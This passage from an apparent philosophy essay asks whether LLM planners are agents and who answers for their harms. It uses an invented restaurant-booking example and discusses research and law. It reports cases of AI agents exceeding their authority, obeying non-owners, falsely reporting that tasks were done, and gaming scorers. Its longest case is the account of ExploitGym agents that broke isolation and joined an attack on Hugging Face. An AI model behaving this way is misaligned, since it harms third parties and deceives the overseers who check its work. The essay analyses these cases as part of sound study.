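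The two views also differ about the top of the scale. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put generating one's own goals one step above balancing many subgoals. If that is right, planners might start to form and reconsider their final goals as they get better at planning. If they became excellent planners and still could not reconsider a goal they were given, the top step would seem to require a different kind of ability. So far, planning has improved much faster than independence in setting final goals, which slightly favours Boyd. But developers train planners to follow instructions, so this pattern may reflect what customers want more than a limit on what better planning can produce.

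A mistake by the planner shows why each view can seem right. Suppose the planner books Anna an outdoor table and it rains. If the experiments show that the planner never responds to the weather, then staying dry was not part of its goal, and by the causal definition it succeeded. Anna will say that it failed, because she judges it by her own purposes. Ben, the clerk, could make the same booking and then recognize for himself that it defeated the point of the dinner. If a planner could do that too, and change its future bookings without Anna having to complain, there would be less reason to think that "agent" has a different sense for the planner than for Ben. If it could fail only by her standards, a graded term would still describe how it pursues a table, but we would need the analogical term to explain what it means for the planner to do the job badly.

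## Whether planners keep to the goals they are given

Boyd makes the factual claim that a planner acts toward goals set by its user. The stronger version of his argument requires only that the final goal come from people. Either claim could be false of a particular planner, whether or not "agent" is an analogical term. By 2026, researchers could check both claims against several experiments and one serious accident.

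### Four sources of a planner's aims

Anna's request is only one influence on what her planner aims at. Suppose she uses it through TableMate (also invented), a booking company that pays for access to the model. TableMate writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that the scaffold places before every customer's request. The model also has tendencies from its training, and it writes its own intermediate goals during the run.

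| Source of the aim | Example in Anna's booking | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | A table for four at about 7.30 for no more than $50 a head | Anna edits her request |
| The deploying company's instructions | Prefer restaurants that pay TableMate a commission | TableMate edits the system prompt |
| Training | Report a finished booking soon, without trying a third restaurant | A developer retrains or replaces the model |
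| Subgoals formed during the run | Find out what dinner costs at Da Marco | The plan changes, for example because Anna drops her price limit |

Anna can't tell from the booking whether her request, TableMate's instruction or the tendency to finish quickly has priority. If Trattoria Lucia pays a commission, the 7.45 table serves all three. She would find out only if they conflicted, for example if a restaurant that pays no commission had a table at exactly 7.30.

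Anna and TableMate each put their goals into words. In training, developers instead reward some behaviour and penalize other behaviour, and the resulting tendency may be one that nobody would have written down. Subgoals don't contradict Boyd's claim as long as the planner drops them once they stop serving the larger goal. If it kept one permanently, it would have a final goal that nobody gave it.

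### How fully models pursue a goal

A planner can have the right goal and make a poor effort. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to measure effort separately from ability, since a weak model may do its best and still fail. They compare a model's average result, *R*, with the result of acting at random, *R₀*, and with the result it would get if it made full use of its abilities, *R\**:

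goal-directedness = (*R* − *R₀*) / (*R\** − *R₀*)

A score of 1 means the model fully used its abilities, and 0 means it did no better than chance. The estimate of *R\** comes from testing each relevant ability in isolation and then simulating how a model with those abilities would do on the whole task.

In the tasks, a model stacked blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall in a text-only world. One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The model could measure any block any number of times, but each measurement was typically off by several per cent. A tower of two randomly chosen blocks averages 15 cm. Suppose a model can measure well enough to reach 17 cm, but its towers average 16 cm. Its score is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5. In harder tasks, the model had to build two towers of nearly equal height while some of its moves went wrong at random and passages from Wikipedia interrupted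 it.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one once and built a poor pair of towers. Adding "really go for it" to another model's instructions helped, but it still performed well below its ability. The models ranked in roughly the same order from task to task, which suggests that the shortfall depends more on the model than on the task.

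Everitt and colleagues measured only pursuit of the goal in the prompt, so their results don't show that the models wanted something else. They point out that developers may also have trained the models to keep answers short and finish promptly, and they compare this with the way people and animals weigh a goal against saving energy. If that explanation is right, both Anna's request and the model's training affect what the planner does. A planner that could compare ten restaurants carefully if she asked for a comparison might settle for the second acceptable one when she asks for a booking.

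The models the study tested are now old, and it left out reasoning models because those models kept inventing the environment's replies. The distinction between effort and ability still applies to newer systems. When a planner fails, we need to know what it was able to do before we can say how firmly it kept to its goal.

### Goals that drift during a long run

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied whether agents keep to a goal under pressure to depart from it. They put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt gave each agent a goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent then received news of more profitable competitors and emails from unhappy stakeholders, but no direct instruction to change its goal.

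The researchers measured drift by comparing each run with an undisturbed one. If an agent normally put 80% of its available money into low-emission companies but put in only 60% under pressure, its drift score was 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. When the prompt only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to cut emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to make profits. Adding a few sentences to tell the agent that this was its "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly in every case.

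Appeals to helpfulness influenced the agents more than blunt demands did. An email saying that higher profits would help pension funds was especially effective, which Arike and colleagues attribute to the continuing influence of training to be helpful, harmless and honest. Some of what they count as drift may therefore be deference to the senders, who had a stake in the fund. A human manager who received the same emails might reasonably wonder whether the goal still stood. Similarly, if Anna's guests all wrote to Ben to say they would prefer sushi, we would hardly blame him for hesitating over the Italian restaurant.

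A second experiment bears more directly on goals that nobody set. Arike and colleagues told the agents to pursue profit first, as a means, and to return to cutting emissions once the fund had reached a certain size. They were looking for early signs of "intrinsification", in which a system adopts a means as a permanent goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of seeking profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 rounds and more than 90,000 tokens, although it sometimes failed to sell a few it already held. When the researchers asked the agents at the end what their goal was, GPT-4o mini gave the wrong one in a large majority of runs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did.

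GPT-4o mini may have adopted profit as its goal, or it may only have kept repeating what it had been doing. To find out which, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking rounds with one long message that repeated a single token. Most drift scores fell sharply, so distance from the original instructions wasn't the main cause. They then restored the separate rounds but replaced the agent's part in them with meaningless text. Drift increased with the number of these rounds, apparently because the models imitated the nonsense. Most of the correlations behind this comparison were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive.

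If they are right, the agent has a habit rather than a new goal, like the rat that keeps pressing its lever. The habit also began with a person's instruction to seek profit. So the experiment gives little support to the idea that planners acquire final goals that no one gave them, but it does show that "acts toward goals set by its user" can be true of an agent at the start of a run and false by the end.

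These tests can also miss a problem. As *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out, a system with a different goal may still behave helpfully because helpfulness serves that goal. Anna would see a steady run of good bookings either way.

### Whose goals an agent adopts

The fund managers worked in a simulation with one clear instruction at the top. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) watched six agents in a messier setting. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to memory, messaging and other tools. Each had an email account, a chat channel and its own virtual computer. Two used Claude Opus 4.6 and four used Kimi K2.5. For two weeks, twenty researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

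Shapira and colleagues distinguish an agent's owner, who configures and controls it, from the provider, which supplies the model. Both influence what the agent does. Anyone else is a non-owner, with no authority over the agent, yet the agents sometimes did what non-owners asked. In the eleven failures the researchers describe in detail, agents disclosed sensitive information, damaged the systems they ran on and passed unsafe practices to one another. One agent disabled its own email program to protect a secret, without properly checking that the secret was gone. Several reported finishing a task when they hadn't.

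A planner that obeys someone other than its owner fails differently from one that has a goal of its own. Suppose the manager of Trattoria Lucia writes to Anna's planner, "Please switch the party to the $90 tasting menu", and it does so. The planner is still a secondary agent in Boyd's sense, because its new goal comes from a person, but it is no longer a reliable agent in the commercial sense, because that person is not Anna. Boyd's phrase "set by its user" combines the two senses, but here the planner fits only the first.

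The same agents showed little initiative. OpenClaw prompted them every 30 minutes to check whether anything needed doing, and they could edit their own instruction files. They could have used these features to pursue a project for days, but they almost never did so unless a person told them how. Instead, they asked their owners for detailed directions. One agent, Ash, did this even after its owner had told it to act autonomously. Faults in the scheduling software may partly explain this, but Shapira and colleagues didn't see more initiative after updating it.

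We can't estimate from the study how often such failures occur, because the researchers were trying to cause them. They also report failed attempts, including one in which an agent refused to help with forged email. Still, if these agents had strong goals of their own, two weeks of nearly unrestricted access to a computer would have been a good opportunity to pursue them, but the researchers mostly saw agents take up other people's goals too readily.

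### Whether there is one agent to have the goal

To say that a planner kept its goal, we have to assume that the same planner was there throughout. Elija Perrier and Michael Timothy Bennett challenge this assumption in *Position: Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* (2025). They set four conditions that anything must meet before it can count as an agent on any theory:

- **Identifiability.** We can tell what belongs to the agent and what belongs to its surroundings.
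- **Continuity.** It remains the same agent while it is running.
- **Persistence.** It is recognizably the same agent when someone starts it again.
- **Consistency.** Its descriptions of itself don't contradict one another, and its actions fit its aims.

Perrier and Bennett argue that language models undermine all four. They point to the model's lack of memory between calls, the randomness of its output and its sensitivity to wording. A model also deals with the world only through text, so whoever controls the text influences what the model treats as its situation. They think memory and other scaffolding help, but that the apparent persistence then reflects how somebody selected and summarized the record.

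If Anna sent the same request twice, one run might book Trattoria Lucia and the other a pizzeria across the square. Nothing in the model links the two runs, and if she swapped their stored notes halfway through, each would continue the other's errand. This makes it hard to say whether she has one planner or two.

Different choices alone are weak evidence that a planner has changed its goal, because Anna herself might pick different restaurants on different Fridays. To show that the goal itself changes, Perrier and Bennett need evidence as well as a description of how models work. The investment experiment gives mixed evidence. Neither Claude 3.5 Sonnet nor GPT-4o mini had memory between calls, but Claude kept its goal through a very long run and GPT-4o mini didn't. So the lack of memory doesn't by itself prevent a planner from keeping its goal within a run. It is more doubtful that planners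 keep their goals across runs, but a single booking doesn't require that.

Their argument is also weaker against secondary agency than against primary agency. Perrier and Bennett accept that companies, which have no bodies, get a stable identity from institutions such as the law. People could similarly give a planner a stable identity through an account name, a fixed record and an owner. Its identity would then depend on people, as its goals do. This is consistent with Boyd, who never claimed that a planner could be an agent independently of the people around it. Perrier and Bennett also recommend measuring how stable such systems are before, during and after deployment, which would be pointless if they were never at all stable.

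### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, discovered a way to exchange messages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to persist and collaborate, and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

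Many of these agents had tasks they couldn't complete. According to OpenAI, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI didn't intend to set impossible tasks, but for some tasks ExploitGym's developers hadn't been able to establish whether the specified weakness was enough to break in.

The published accounts differ on what the agents were looking for. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that they were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. OpenAI's August report also describes agents trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR concluded that they seemed to be looking for clues about the scorer, the program that would decide whether they had passed. Many had already worked out that their task was impossible, so they had no solution to steal. They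 expected the scorer to read their records and reject any answer they had reached by a forbidden route, so they looked for a way to fool it. In fact, OpenAI hadn't built in such a check.

METR's version better fits the large share of impossible tasks, and it draws on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' written reasoning. But the investigators had only six days at OpenAI and left most of the reading to AI agents, which made errors and ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. A model's written reasoning can also be an inaccurate record of what led to its behaviour. We can read METR's statements that agents "believed" something as summaries of what the agents wrote and did, without deciding whether Hattiangadi would call it a belief.

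The agents' instructions clearly allowed them to use only the specified weakness. METR found that they recognized the attack as outside their task and unethical. Even so, of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined in.

### The assigned goal, badly pursued

One reading is that the agents were doing what OpenAI had asked, but by unacceptable means. Fenoglio interprets the incident this way, calling it unsupervised execution, and OpenAI describes the agents' actions as a by-product of attempts to solve the evaluation. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune that the agent he had studied "wasn't trying to break things" but was finding out what it could do. On this reading, the label "secondary agent" still applies, because the agents were pursuing the goal OpenAI had given them.

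But "badly" covers two different faults. A planner might break a rule to get Anna a real table, which is a forbidden means to the right end, or it might send her a forged confirmation, which replaces the end with a sign of it. Experiments like those of Kenton and colleagues can distinguish these faults, and the impossible tasks were in effect an accidental experiment of this kind. The agents couldn't break into their targets in the specified way, but they might still get a passing mark, and they went to great lengths to do so.

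The agents may not have been after the mark all along. METR found that most messages in the first hours concerned valid solutions, and that the emphasis later shifted to fooling the scorer. Perhaps the agents would have settled for a mark only when nothing better was available. But nobody at OpenAI had asked for a mark without a working solution, and an agent that understood its task could have reported that the task was impossible. So the assigned goal explains the agents' early behavior better than their later behavior.

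### A goal that came from training

Training could explain the rest. When OpenAI reviewed the training of the models involved, it found that cheating had become more common as training went on. For example, one agent that had to recreate a program without seeing the original found a way to copy it, and the training process rewarded it. Agents also probed systems unrelated to their task more often. OpenAI thinks the unofficial messaging grew out of exercises in which agents collaborate through an approved tool.

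The evidence for this comes from OpenAI itself, and its published figures on probing cover only part of one training run that contributed to the research model. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour arose. Still, the explanation is plausible because it accounts for a tendency that appeared in hundreds of agents at once, in tasks as different as completing a spreadsheet and breaking into software.

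If this explanation is right, the agents' goal was derived from training, not from the user, so Boyd's original wording is false of them. The wider claim that a planner's final goal comes from people is true only in a weak sense, because OpenAI caused the tendency without choosing it. Similarly, a dog that a shepherd bred to chase sheep may chase cars because of its breeding, but it doesn't do so on the shepherd's behalf.

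This reading also complicates the idea that people's purposes determine whether a planner has succeeded. An agent that fooled the scorer would have failed by OpenAI's standards but done what training had rewarded in similar cases. Boyd can reply that this is still a failure, since the scorer existed only to serve OpenAI's purposes. That seems right as a judgement of the agent's work, but it is less convincing as an account of what the agent was pursuing.

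A later experiment by OpenAI suggests that the tendency is less fixed than the dog's. When the company reran such tests with the system prompt and surrounding software it uses in its products, the models' propensity to break into systems outside their task fell by a factor of more than 100. The result is preliminary, and because OpenAI changed the instructions and the software together, it doesn't show how much the instructions contributed. The agents in July also ignored an instruction to use only one route. Still, the result makes the trained tendency look more like a default that the deploying company can usually override than a final goal that the model pursues regardless of instructions. "Secondary agent" is therefore still a fair label, provided that "secondary" means dependent on what people do, including their mistakes.

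### A goal that nobody set

Some agents put their own tasks at risk to help other agents, which is the most striking evidence for a goal that nobody set. According to METR, agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail, so that the rest could learn how the scorer worked. Others recruited volunteers by pressing agents that had little of their budget left. An agent that gives up its chance of passing isn't pursuing the goal in its prompt or maximizing its own score.

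The sacrifice was often smaller than it sounds. Recruiters told some agents that they had nothing to lose, because those agents had already seen an answer and expected the scorer to penalize them for it. OpenAI had trained the research model to collaborate, and agents may have taken messages from others as instructions, much as the OpenClaw agents obeyed non-owners. The collective project also served the kind of goal each agent had started with, which was to get a passing mark. Interest in Hugging Face fell after the attack produced nothing that would help fool the scorer, although many runs had ended by then, including those of the main coordinators.

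So a goal that nobody set is possible here, but the other explanations need fewer assumptions. Such a goal would be more likely if agents kept helping the group after passing their own tests, or helped on unrelated tasks where cooperation brought no benefit. It is also unclear whether the goal would have belonged to 1,200 agents with similar aims or to a single group agent of the kind List describes, with aims that no member had alone. Perrier and Bennett's first condition, that we can say where an agent begins and ends, is hard to meet in practice here.

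If further evidence did show such a goal, the stronger version of Boyd's argument would fail for these agents. They still might not be agents in the primary sense, which also requires the ability to judge which goals are worth pursuing. The July transcripts are ambiguous about that ability. The agents could recognize that the attack was wrong, and a person who knowingly does wrong is a full agent. But the attack was a means to a passing mark. To show that it could judge its ends, an agent would have had to ask whether that mark was worth having on a task that nobody could do.

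## Who is responsible for what a planner does

Suppose Trattoria Lucia has no free table on Friday. Anna's planner discovers that anyone can cancel a reservation on the restaurant's booking page by changing a number in the web address. The planner cancels the 7.30 booking of a stranger, Mr Okafor, and takes the table for Anna. He arrives with his family for his mother's birthday, finds that he has no table, and loses a $100 deposit.

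When he asks who is responsible, he could mean three things. The planner's command, Anna's request and the badly built website all contributed to the harm, so all three are causally responsible. Moral responsibility is about who deserves blame, and legal responsibility is about who must pay compensation or accept punishment. Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, distinguishes causal from moral responsibility, since we can trace an outcome to a system's action without deciding whether the system is the kind of thing we can blame. Legal responsibility can differ from both. A manufacturer may have to pay for a defective product even if it took every reasonable care, and people often behave badly without breaking any law.

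Nobody disputes that a planner can be causally responsible, since bleach can be too. The dispute is about blame and the law.

### The responsibility-gap argument

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004, writing about machines that keep learning in use, so that the manufacturer's instructions no longer determine what they do. In 2007, Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons. He imagined one that bombs enemy soldiers who have already surrendered, and thought we could not fairly blame the programmer, the commanding officer or the weapon itself. He concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

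Applied to Mr Okafor's table, the argument runs:

1. People deserve blame for an act only if they had control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. Neither Anna nor the people who built the planner had control over this cancellation or could have foreseen it.
3. The planner cannot deserve blame.
4. Therefore, nobody deserves blame for the cancellation.

Premise 2 is plausible as a claim about one particular act. Anna knew nothing about the flaw in the website, and the model's developers had probably never heard of Trattoria Lucia. But if premise 1 also concerns particular acts, it is too strict. We blame a drunk driver who hits a pedestrian, even though he didn't know he would hit anyone, because he could foresee that sort of accident.

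If premise 1 requires only that people could have foreseen that *kind* of act, it is much more plausible, but premise 2 is then harder to defend. A company that lets a planner use other people's websites can foresee that the planner might misuse one of them. The argument needs both premises to be true on the same reading, so it shows a gap only when a planner causes a kind of harm that nobody could reasonably have expected.

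Such cases may be rare, and we already accept something similar when lightning burns down a house. Defenders of the argument can reply that lightning is different because nobody would deserve blame for the fire, whereas a person who cancelled Mr Okafor's booking would deserve blame. That difference explains why he feels that somebody owes him an apology, but it doesn't show that somebody does.

### Supervisors and people who take risks

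The philosopher Sven Nyholm rejected premise 2 in a 2018 article on self-driving cars and military robots. He granted that such machines have a kind of agency, but said that they defer to the goals of the people who supervise them. In his view, a person and such a machine act together, much as a manager and a subordinate do. The problem is then to identify which people were in charge. Nyholm suggested asking whose preferences the machine was serving, who could monitor it, and who could stop it or change how it works.

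For a planner, those questions can have different answers. The planner served Anna's preferences, but TableMate, the company whose service she used, could monitor it, and only the model's developer could retrain it. Anna typed one sentence and went back to work. She was a supervisor only in a very weak sense, if at all, and blaming her for everything the planner did would be like blaming a restaurant customer for what happens in the kitchen. Nyholm's account fits TableMate better, since it could have watched for cancellations of other people's bookings.

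A second reply is that nobody had control over the cancellation, but somebody chose to put an unpredictable system where it could hurt strangers. That was an ordinary human choice, and the people who made it deserve blame if it was reckless or careless. Similarly, a farmer who leaves a gate open beside a busy road can't control where his cows go, but he is still at fault because he could have shut the gate.

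Sparrow anticipated this reply. An officer who sends out an autonomous weapon may accept the risk that it will attack the wrong people, but Sparrow thought that holding the officer responsible becomes less fair as the weapon's own decisions matter more. This is partly right, because the more the officer's orders leave open, the less the attack reflects them. But a less predictable weapon also gives him a stronger reason not to use it, so he may be more to blame for sending it out even though he has less control over the attack.

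The reply has a limit. Suppose TableMate tested the planner thoroughly, blocked every misuse it could think of, and monitored its runs. If the planner still took Mr Okafor's table, TableMate took a reasonable risk that turned out badly. It should return his deposit, but it is hard to see why it should feel guilty.

### Whether sampling can be choosing

According to Premise 3, the planner itself cannot deserve blame. Keshet (2026) defends this claim in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, arguing that only an agent capable of commitment can be morally responsible. Such an agent takes its actions as its own and can answer for them, justify them or disown them. For example, someone who makes a promise can later recognize that she has broken it. A man who injures a bystander during an epileptic seizure has made no such commitment, and we don't blame him.

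Keshet thinks commitment requires two things that language models lack. The first is intrinsic intentionality, as opposed to the derived kind that a menu has. A thermometer that wrongly shows 22°C is faulty but not mistaken, because the number means nothing to it. The second is the capacity to attribute actions to oneself.

The "sampling" in the title is the software's random draw of each token from the model's probabilities. Keshet argues, correctly, that the draw makes the output unpredictable without making it anybody's choice, but this only refutes the view that randomness makes a planner free. Developers can turn the randomness off by always taking the most probable token, and the planner could still switch from Da Marco to Trattoria Lucia when Da Marco had no suitable table. What matters is whether the process that produces the probabilities responds to reasons.

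Keshet denies that it does, partly because of how models learn. He describes training in which a model predicts the next token of text that people wrote and never works from its own output. This is accurate for the first stage, but developers now usually add a later one in which they reward a model's successful attempts at tasks, which does much to make it useful as a planner. Learning from one's own attempts isn't commitment, but Keshet's case would be stronger if he had shown why not.

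He also considers compatibilists, who think an action can be free even if earlier causes determined it, as long as the agent responded to reasons. He accepts their standard and says that models fail it. His example is a model that says in one conversation that people ought to keep promises, justifies breaking them in another, and can't reconcile the two. Researchers could test that capacity by showing the model both answers. But Keshet would not accept success as proof, since he holds that matching human behaviour can't show that a system's states mean anything to it. His argument therefore depends mostly on denying that models have intrinsic intentionality, and the evidence from the Othello model makes that harder to deny confidently.

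Keshet concludes that responsibility "remains with human designers, deployers, users, and institutions". But his premises support only the claim that the planner can't deserve blame, which is also a premise of the argument for a responsibility gap. If a machine can't be responsible, either people are or nobody is, and we need the points about supervision and risk to rule out that nobody is.

### What each view of agency implies about the gap

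If a planner is a tool, as Holtgrave thinks, a harm has one of the usual explanations: the user misused it, the maker sold a defective product, or there was an accident. This works well if Anna typed "get me that table, whatever it takes". But if she made an ordinary request and the planner found a way around an obstacle, as its makers had designed it to do, the cancellation is hard to classify as either misuse or a defect. Supporters of the tool view can call it a design defect, on the grounds that a good planner would recognize which obstacles to leave alone.

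If a planner is a secondary agent, it did cancel the booking, in a secondary sense of "did", but its final goal came from people. Boyd's account directs attention to where that goal came from and where the planner got its tendency to pursue it by cancelling other people's reservations. Investigators could rerun the task, changing Anna's wording, TableMate's system prompt or the model, to see which changes stop the cancellations.

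But someone can be a source of what a planner does without being to blame for it. Anna's request for dinner is a source of everything the planner did, and there was nothing wrong with the request. To blame someone, we also have to show that he or she should have known better. If the tendency came from training the developer conducted with proper care, the secondary-agent view leaves the same gap in responsibility as the tool view. Its advantage is that it recognizes several possible sources and doesn't force us to choose between a bad user and a bad product.

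Someone who thinks a planner is a primary agent needs a further argument to reject premise 3, since cats are agents too and nobody holds them responsible. Dai quotes three conditions for responsibility from List and Pettit. The agent must face a choice between doing right and wrong, be able to judge the options morally, and have the control needed to choose between them.

Dai focuses on control because a system that can represent moral judgements may still be unable to act on them. This is a serious problem for a chatbot that depends on other people to act on what it writes, but less so for Anna's planner, which had the tools to cancel the booking and could have left it alone. It is harder to determine whether the planner can judge such a choice or only produce the sentences of someone who can.

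Even if a planner met all three conditions, Anna and TableMate might deserve just as much blame as before. If Anna told Ben to get the table by any means and he broke into the booking system, they would both have done wrong, and Ben's guilt would not reduce hers, because blame isn't a fixed amount to be divided between them. On the primary-agent view, the planner could be responsible too, but everyone else who was responsible would remain so.

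### Treating the planner's responsibility as a fiction

In *Fictionalism about Agentic AI*, Fisher proposes that we keep talking about AI agents as responsible while openly treating this as make-believe. When children pretend that the living-room floor is lava, it is true within the game that anyone who touches the floor gets burned. Fisher thinks statements about AI agents work in a similar way, in that an AI agent is a moral agent and can answer for things only within a story that developers write.

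Fisher thinks that treating AI agents as fictional characters can help close responsibility gaps. In his main example, a psychiatrist relies on an AI agent's advice and prescribes the wrong drug. The psychiatrist didn't make the recommendation, and blaming the software does no good. Fisher argues that if everyone had understood from the start that the "AI provider" was a fictional character, the psychiatrist and patient would have been less inclined to treat it as an oracle, and the psychiatrist and the system of care would have accepted responsibility for what it recommended. He wants laws and technical standards to state the fiction explicitly.

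But in this example people fill the gap by agreeing to answer for the advice, and they could do that without the fiction. The fiction may still help by reminding them what they are dealing with. It also lets people keep saying "the agent cancelled the booking" without claiming anything about its mind, although Boyd would object that the sentence is true in a secondary sense and needs no pretence.

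The proposal also gives developers too much power. Fisher has developers write the fiction, and he allows one in which the AI agent is responsible. TableMate could write in its terms of service that the planner answers for its own mistakes. Mr Okafor never agreed to that, and the planner has no money of its own to refund his deposit. A company's legal personality is also in some sense an invention, but companies avoid this problem because they own property that a court can take. Fisher does say that the pretence must not deceive users and that regulators should help to determine the details. Those rules would have to specify who pays when the fiction makes the planner responsible.

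### Whether people cheat more through a machine

Users who can say "the machine did it" may also give instructions that they would be ashamed to carry out themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this in a series of experiments (*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, *Nature*, 2025). Participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and earned one US cent for each point they reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents, and one who reported a six every time earned 60.

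In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to have a simple program report for them. The groups that used the program instructed it in different ways. A second study, with 801 people, let participants in the delegation groups choose whether to delegate. About half did, and the results were very similar.

| How participants reported | Approximate share who were honest |
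|---|---|
| They reported each roll themselves | 95% |
| They wrote a rule for each number, such as "if the roll is 3, report 3" | 75% |
| They chose a set of example reports for the program to learn from | 50% |
| They set a goal on a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | 15% |

People who wrote rules had to spell out the lie, but people who turned the dial only had to express an interest in profit. Köbis and colleagues think vague instructions let people profit from cheating while still seeing themselves as honest.

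Part of the drop to 15% may come from the design of the dial. It had seven settings, and only the one at the "accuracy" end counted as honest, so someone choosing at random would have counted as a cheat six times out of seven. But the pattern held when the researchers instead measured the size of the reported numbers, and when they changed the labels on the dial. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than the exact percentage.

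Anna instructs her planner in ordinary sentences. In a third study, 390 people did the same, writing instructions for a human agent and for a language model. Participants classified about a quarter of their own instructions as asking for some cheating, a far smaller share than with the dial. There was no clear sign that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to.

When the instructions called for reporting a six every time, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied in 98% of cases, and Llama 3.3 in 79%. Human agents complied with only about 25% to 40% of requests for full cheating across this study and a similar one about evading a tax that went to the Red Cross, although they lost money by refusing. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's message reduced the models' compliance more than general reminders about honesty did. All four models are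 now old, and later ones may behave differently.

The experiments weaken the excuse that a user couldn't foresee a particular act. A participant who turned the dial to "maximize profit" didn't know which rolls the program would misreport, but he was plainly responsible for the result. The experiments also show that replacing a clerk with a program removes someone who might refuse. If Anna had hinted to Ben that she didn't care how he got the table, he might have refused to take Mr Okafor's. If he had agreed, he would have shared the blame. With an obedient planner, more depends on Anna's own conscience, which is easier to ignore when her request is vague.

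### Why agency law requires a person

Agency law concerns people who act for others, so its rules may not apply to planners. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) cites the standard American summary of the subject, the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, which defines agency as a relationship between one "person" and another. The principal agrees that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents to do so.

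In law, an agent owes the principal loyalty and care, and may have to pay if it breaches those duties or exceeds its authority. An agent must therefore be able to hold duties and lose property. Companies can do both, so they may be agents, but a program owns nothing and can't consent. American agency law adopts the tool view on this point. According to a comment in the *Restatement*, a computer program is an instrument of whoever uses it, even when it malfunctions in a way that neither its designer nor its user anticipated.

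Kolt nevertheless thinks lawyers can learn a good deal about AI from agency law. He combines it with the economic theory of principals and agents, which studies what goes wrong when people delegate. His example is a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user hasn't said which methods are acceptable, when the agent must ask for permission, or whether it may pass work to other agents. Centuries of disputes about human agents have produced principles for answering such questions.

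Anna's planner raises the same problems on a smaller scale. It has processed web pages she hasn't seen, so she can't easily check its work. It has discretion, because she didn't say what it may do to get a table. Its loyalty is uncertain if TableMate has instructed it to prefer restaurants that pay commission. Kolt argues that the usual remedies (incentives, monitoring and penalties) may not work well on systems that quickly make large numbers of decisions people can't interpret. The threat of losing his job could deter Ben, but it is unclear what would deter a planner. Kolt wants new legal and technical arrangements, including liability rules, to make up for the weaknesses of the usual remedies.

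Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, survey the ways American courts might handle such harms in the meantime. Mr Okafor could try several of these approaches.

| Legal theory | Who might have to pay | What he would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Product liability | The model's developer, or another company in the supply chain | A defect in the design, manufacture or warnings caused his loss |
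| Negligent selection | TableMate or Anna | They took too little care in choosing this planner for the task |
| Negligent supervision | TableMate or Anna | They took too little care in monitoring or controlling it |
| Vicarious liability | TableMate or Anna | The planner wronged him while doing its assigned job, under their control |

The first treats the planner as a product, and the other three treat it more like an employee. Gabison and Xian suggest that as AI agents become more autonomous, rules for services may fit them better than rules for goods. But vicarious liability normally makes an employer pay for an employee's wrong, and a court would have to decide whether a program can commit one. Gabison and Xian also note that language-model agents can't consent to an agency relationship, which is one reason many lawyers prefer product liability. Product liability would place the cost on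 the companies best able to prevent the harm, although developers object that they can't predict how customers will use their systems.

### *Moffatt v. Air Canada* and California's AB 316

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline tried to blame its chatbot for a wrong answer, but British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline liable. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It wrongly replied that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days, and the airline refused to pay. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees, for negligent misrepresentation.

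Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

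Treating the chatbot as an employee would not have helped Air Canada, because companies are usually liable for what their staff tell customers. To avoid liability, the airline needed the chatbot to be an independent party. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a program that gave bad information, not a planner that acted on its own. It is still a useful example of a tribunal declining to create a responsibility gap at a company's request.

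California has put a similar rule into statute. Under AB 316, which has applied since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If Mr Okafor sued in California, neither Anna nor TableMate nor the developer could argue that the planner had acted by itself.

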